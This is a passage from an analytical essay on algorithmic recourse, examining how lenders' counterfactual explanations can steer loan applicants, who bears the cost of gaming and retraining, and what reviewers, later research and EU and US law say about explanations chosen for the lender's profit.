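The bank's utility falls as λ rises, but its policy still yields higher utility than both the ordinary threshold rule and the best threshold rule for people who respond, until almost all change is gaming. The advantage also remains when the estimated outcomes and costs contain random errors, unless the errors are exceptionally large.

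This is less reassuring for a bank that gives explanations. Under full disclosure, people can game the alternative policies too, so every policy in the comparison is open to gaming. A bank could also choose to give no explanations, in which case nobody in the model changes their features, so nobody games the policy.

The lending case shows the difference. Suppose the bank uses both explanations, and a fraction v of each apparent improvement is real. Customers who come down from $5,000 now repay with probability 0.4 + 0.5v, and those who come down from $7,000 with probability 0.2 + 0.5v. The bank has promised loans to all of them, and its profit per applicant is

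−0.05 + 0.25v.

If all the improvement is real, the bank earns 0.20 per applicant, as before. If none is, it loses 0.05. It would earn 0.09 without giving any explanations, so it gains from these explanations only if more than 56% of the improvement is real. The threshold would be different in other populations, and it could be much higher than the λ test suggests.

### When the lender retrains its model

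The analysis so far assumes that the bank keeps its promise to approve everyone who follows its advice, but many real lenders make no such promise and retrain their models regularly. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study when advice still works after many people have acted on it and the lender has retrained its model on the results.

They use another hiring example. A company's model has learned that good programmers tend to have either a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to get the degree or to post more code. Getting the degree teaches them something, but GitHub activity is easy to fake with tools that generate it every day. If enough applicants use these tools, the retrained model will learn to ignore the activity, and applicants who followed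 the advice to post more code will be rejected again.

König and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can fail in this way only if it tells people to change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or if the decision or the advice depends on such an effect. This dependence can make even advice to get a degree fail. In one of their constructed cases, 55% of the original applicants with both a degree and GitHub activity are qualified. The company rejects only people who score low on a hidden trait, autonomy, and when these people get a degree, only about 18% become qualified. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with that profile, including the applicants who already had it.

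König and colleagues also ran simulations in five invented settings and in one fitted to real data on college grades. Standard counterfactual explanations did badly. In the grades setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed them dropped by nearly 80% after retraining. Advice that aimed to make people truly qualified kept its acceptance rate in all six settings. They had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the simulations show how badly advice can fail but don't measure how often it does. They recommend that lenders stop relying on standard counterfactual explanations.

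The explanations in the 2020 paper differ from those König and colleagues tested, which take the least effort to follow, but they are open to the same objection because the algorithms don't distinguish causes from effects. The bank bears the loss from gaming if it keeps its promise, but shifts that loss to applicants if it retrains its model and doesn't honor its old advice.

### Building causes into the model

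*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) designs the model and the advice together, as Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez did, but adds a causal graph. Changing one feature can then change others; for example, a higher income also raises savings. The change also affects the true outcome separately from the predicted one. The lender wants accurate predictions rather than the highest profit. It announces a scoring rule, people make the changes that are most worthwhile for them, and the lender retrains on the new population. This repeats until retraining no longer changes the rule.

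They tested the method on simulated loan applications and on the same Taiwanese card data. After people had responded, the method's rules predicted better than a rule trained in the ordinary way, and the gap grew as people became able to change more. When responses were strong in the simulated data, complete retraining in every round never converged, but small adjustments made steady progress.

These experiments don't show that the advice would make real customers more likely to repay. Avasarala and colleagues replaced the recorded defaults with scores from a logistic regression and used regression on the same data to estimate the strength of each causal link. The customers in the test respond exactly as the causal model predicts. The method assumes the causal graph is already known, so a bank would have to obtain it separately.

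Even the right graph would leave some uncertainty, because people's circumstances change between attempts. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a student who fails an exam and is told to attend office hours before she retakes it. Her ability will be much the same two weeks later, but her sleep and stress may not be. Records that show each person only once can't be used to estimate how closely the two attempts are linked, which requires data on the same people before and after they act on advice. To test their method for such data, Plečko and colleagues had to generate the before-and-after pairs from the records of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit.

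### How real people respond

The closest thing to a test of actual behavior is a large field experiment in Kenya. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimated how hard it was for people to manipulate different kinds of behavior, and built decision rules that accounted for this and did better than standard ones. The method is meant to work even when people can see the whole rule, so it is closer to the full disclosure of the companion study than to individual explanations. It also treats people's responses as manipulation to guard against, so its success is not evidence that people improve.

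*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) asked annotators to put themselves in the place of 100 people from an income dataset, each with made-up preferences about what to change. The annotators found only 33% of the recommendations from the method of Ustun and colleagues reasonable, compared with 60% from a method designed for cases where the lender doesn't know how hard people find each change. If a bank misjudges that difficulty this badly, many applicants will ignore explanations that the model predicts they will follow.

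In *GAM Coach* (2023), participants pretended to be rejected loan applicants and used an interactive tool until they found at least one plan they were satisfied with. They could choose one of the tool's first suggestions or enter their own preferences and get new ones. Some suggestions made little sense, such as earning less to get the loan, and the researchers asked participants to report any they noticed. No one had to carry out a plan, so the study can't show how many would have done so, or whether they would then have repaid a loan.

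## Who gains when explanations are used as incentives

Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez argue in the NeurIPS paper's closing statement on broader impact that their kind of explanation can make transparency "desirable for both sides". Decision makers are usually reluctant to reveal their policies because they fear exposing trade secrets. But if they choose explanations with people's responses in mind, they can raise their profits considerably, and the same explanations help applicants improve.

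Tsirtsis opens his 2025 thesis with the story of a fictional community bank that publishes its loan criteria. Within months, approvals rise, defaults drop and the local economy begins to thrive.

Within the model, the tests support the claim about profits, but the claim about applicants is harder to defend. "Transparency" here means that a rejected applicant learns one way to get accepted, chosen by the bank, and nothing else about the policy. Even if every improvement is real, the effort and expense fall on her, and they can outweigh everything she gains by becoming a safer borrower.

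### The student's two plans

The appendix to the NeurIPS paper has an example from the Taiwanese card data. Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez randomly picked a customer who would follow both the explanation from the minimum-cost baseline and the one from their greedy algorithm. The customer is an unmarried female university student under 25.

| | Now | Minimum-cost plan | Greedy algorithm's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
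| Most recent bill | $2,145 | $2,003 | $1,750 |
| Months of high spending, out of six | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest payment in six months | $191 | $188 | $221 |
| Risk of default | 16% | 13% | 11% |

The bank in this test accepts anyone with a risk of 15% or less, so she misses the cutoff by about one percentage point. Either plan would get her the credit. The bank prefers the second because it earns 0.04 on a customer with an 11% risk and only 0.02 on one with a 13% risk.

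Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez expect the complaint that the bank is being selfish. They answer that the harder plan improves the applicant's finances more and is therefore likely to leave her better off in the long run. They add that she would be "willing" (their quotation marks) to follow either plan. She is willing in that the credit is worth the effort to her, but she hears about only one plan, so she can't choose the easier one.

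The model leaves out the long-run benefit. In it, an applicant's only benefit is her chance of being accepted, so both plans benefit her equally and the one that takes less effort is better for her. If applicants care about their long-run finances, the model is also wrong about which explanations they will follow.

The harder plan lowers the student's risk of default by two more percentage points. In this test, each percentile point added to her largest change raises the plan's cost to her by 0.02, where an approval is worth 1. If a default would hurt her as much as the credit helps her, the harder plan is in her interest only when it adds at most one percentile point to that change. The paper doesn't give the cost of either plan.

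In the invented lending case, the customer who owes $5,000 needs extra effort to reduce her debt to $2,000 instead of $4,000. That effort is 0.5 on a scale where the loan's benefit to her is 1, and it raises her chance of repaying from 0.7 to 0.9. The extra effort is worthwhile for her only if a default would hurt her at least 2.5 times as much as the loan helps her. This may well be true of some customers, since a default can shut a person out of credit for years, but the algorithm recommends $2,000 to the others too.

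Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez measured applicants' costs in a test on synthetic data, with 200 feature values and randomly drawn outcomes and costs. Applicants' average cost was higher under both of their algorithms than under the minimum-cost and diverse baselines. They cite this result to support their point about long-term well-being, although it covers only applicants' costs.

### Good customers turned away

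If the bank keeps the threshold rule, its explanations can't leave anyone worse off, by the model's measure, than no explanation would. The people it accepts still get their loans without changing anything, and the people it rejects make a change only if the loan is worth it to them. This is no longer guaranteed if the bank also chooses its policy, because it may then refuse people it used to accept.

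In the paper's three-value example, the threshold rule accepts every applicant without requiring any change. Under the bank's best policy, 80% of applicants have to make a change that costs 0.3 to be approved, and another 10% have to make one that costs 0.4, an average of 0.28 across all applicants. The bank's profit more than doubles, but 90% of applicants are worse off and the other 10% gain nothing.

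The defense from long-term well-being is stronger for these applicants than for the student. Most of them raise their chance of repaying from 0.5 to 1.0, so the change is worth its cost of 0.3 if a default would hurt them at least 0.6 times as much as the loan helps them. But the bank would apply the same policy even if the improvement were tiny. A customer with an 80% chance of repaying could lose her loan because the bank wants to get her to 81%, even if the change costs her nearly as much as the loan is worth to her.

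The lending case shows when both sides gain. The last column shows what applicants keep on average, which is their chance of a loan minus the cost of any changes they make, taken over all applicants.

| What the bank does | Share who get a loan | Bank's profit | What applicants keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the threshold rule and explains nothing | 50% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Publishes the threshold rule | 100% | 0.14 | 0.73 |
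| Keeps the threshold rule and recommends $2,000 or $4,000 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Refuses customers who owe $4,000 and recommends only $2,000 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The bank's profit is measured in repaid loans and the applicants' gain in approvals, so the two can't be added together, but each can be compared separately. Publishing the rule and recommending targets under it are both better for everyone than explaining nothing, so the claim in the broader impact statement is true of them. Applicants do best when the bank publishes its rule. The bank does best when it turns good customers away, and applicants then gain less than if it had explained nothing.

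More people get loans in the last row than in the first, but applicants as a group are worse off, so a rise in approvals is weak evidence that applicants have gained. In the game with explanations, the best policy always approves at least as many people as the threshold rule, because the bank refuses a profitable customer only if it gives her an explanation that she will follow.

Even approvals can fall under a published policy. In the example from Tsirtsis and colleagues where the best published policy uses a lottery, the ordinary threshold rule would accept everyone. Under the lottery, 90% of people make the effort to move up a step, approvals drop to 85%, and people's average benefit after subtracting that effort falls from 1 to 0.58.

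### What the reviewers asked for

Before the paper came out, a NeurIPS reviewer called the approach "inherently extractive", because the decision maker can and will impose a cost of 0.5 on a person to raise its own utility by 0.01. The hope stated in the paper was that the improvement would be worth it to both sides, but the reviewer saw no guarantee of that.

The reviewer wanted the experiments to show whether total welfare rises and whether anyone ends up worse off than before. The paper's three-value example already answers the second question. The reviewer also suggested a comparison with a world in which people know the chance of repayment for each set of features and choose their own level of risk. In lending, that is close to publishing the threshold rule, which is the best of the four options for applicants.

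Another reviewer worried that decision makers could use the explanations to manipulate people. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer listed the paper's exclusive focus on the decision maker's utility among its strong assumptions and encouraged the authors to address it.

The published paper reflects some of the reviewers' other advice. For example, it defines the cost function in the main text, as the first of these reviewers had asked. But it has no experiment on welfare, and its broader impact statement does not mention the risk that the techniques could favor decision makers at the expense of applicants, which the same reviewer had wanted it to discuss.

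### Better off than what?

A later result appears to answer the charge of extraction. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) prove that a recommendation never leaves a person worse off than if she had not changed, provided the decision maker also tells her what outcome the change will bring. She can then weigh that outcome against the effort of changing, and she ignores the recommendation if the change isn't worth it.

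Other kinds of explanation lack this property. In one of their examples, an insurer computes a customer's risk score by squaring a feature. Her feature value is 5, so her score is 25. The insurer explains the score with a straight line that fits the curve well near her current value. From the line, she expects that lowering the feature to 2 will cut her score by 30. The change costs her 27, so she makes it. Her score falls by only 21, which leaves her 6 worse off.

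Vo and colleagues simulated 100 people who responded to different explanations. LIME, a popular method that explains predictions with simple approximations of the model, led 95% of them to make changes that left them worse off. Recommendations left nobody worse off, even when the researchers generated them at random.

So recommendations don't mislead people, but the NeurIPS reviewer had a different complaint. Vo and colleagues compare following a recommendation with staying put under the same decision rule, and in their experiments the decision maker designs that rule together with the recommendations. In the three-value example, most applicants keep 0.7 if they follow the bank's recommendation and nothing if they stay put, so the recommendation counts as harmless. But they would get nothing by staying put only because the bank has decided to refuse them, whereas under the old rule they kept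 1.

The comparison also leaves out any easier recommendation the bank could have made. Vo and colleagues briefly consider a version in which each person receives several recommendations and picks one, and find that their no-harm result still holds under some technical assumptions. This would help with the second problem, because a customer who owes $5,000 and hears about both targets would choose $4,000.

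### Advice about a hidden rule

The bank in the 2020 paper promises a loan to anyone who does what it recommends. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that makes no such promise. The applicant doesn't know the lender's rule, but she has some idea of what it might be, and she knows how the lender decides what to advise. She treats the advice as evidence about the rule and then does whatever seems best for her.

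In their main example, an applicant could pay off some of her debt. This might get her the loan, but her credit score might be too low for it to help, or high enough that she would get the loan anyway. The lender wants her to pay off the debt in all three cases, so it advises her to do so whenever it would make a difference, and sometimes when it wouldn't. If the lender doesn't give useless advice too often, she does best to follow it, even though she knows some of it is useless.

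Suppose paying off a debt costs a loan applicant 1, turning a refusal into an approval is worth 2 to her, and there is a 40% chance that paying would make the difference. By the formula that Harris and colleagues derive, the lender can advise her to pay in every case where paying would help and in two thirds of the cases where it wouldn't. She gets this advice 80% of the time, and it helps her in half of those cases, so on average she breaks even. If the lender revealed its rule, she would pay only when it helped and would gain 0.4 on average.

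Harris and colleagues write that neither side is ever worse off in expectation when the lender uses the best advice of this kind. For the applicant, this is true compared with hearing nothing, but not compared with full disclosure. In the numerical case, she would do nothing if she heard nothing, and would break even, as she does with the advice. Harris and colleagues also ran simulations based on data about 9,282 home-equity customers, but they report only the lender's utility. The lender gained more from giving advice when applicants were less certain about the rule.

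### Who chooses the explanation

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warned that partial explanations give companies a new kind of power, because somebody has to decide which part of the rule to reveal. For example, a lender that tells an applicant how to qualify must have an interest rate in mind. It could let her choose the rate, pick the one it thinks is right for her, or pick the most profitable one. They write that this power leads to "beneficent paternalism" at best and "self-dealing" at worst.

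Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez cite this article when they discuss the conflict between explanations and trade secrets, but they don't take up its warning.

A lender would also find it hard to choose explanations in the applicant's interest, because it would need to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues consider collecting this information itself a threat to her autonomy. The bank in the 2020 model already knows how hard every change would be for her, but it uses this to work out how much it can ask of her. It could instead offer her several options or let her explore the rule with an interactive tool. Barocas and colleagues point out that this may eventually reveal the whole model, so they expect companies to resist it.

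The law only partly limits this power. In the United States, creditors must give the actual reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four, and a recommended target does not count as a reason. They need not say what change would be enough. A bank that refused a profitable customer to make her improve would find it awkward to state its actual reason, which is arguably that it expects her to come back as a safer borrower.

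In 2019, scholars were still debating whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

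The court also suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling a person to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but it is not clear that the most profitable one would meet the duty. A bank that tells the customer who owes $5,000 to reduce her debt to $2,000 has told her something true, but has left out that $4,000 would have been enough.
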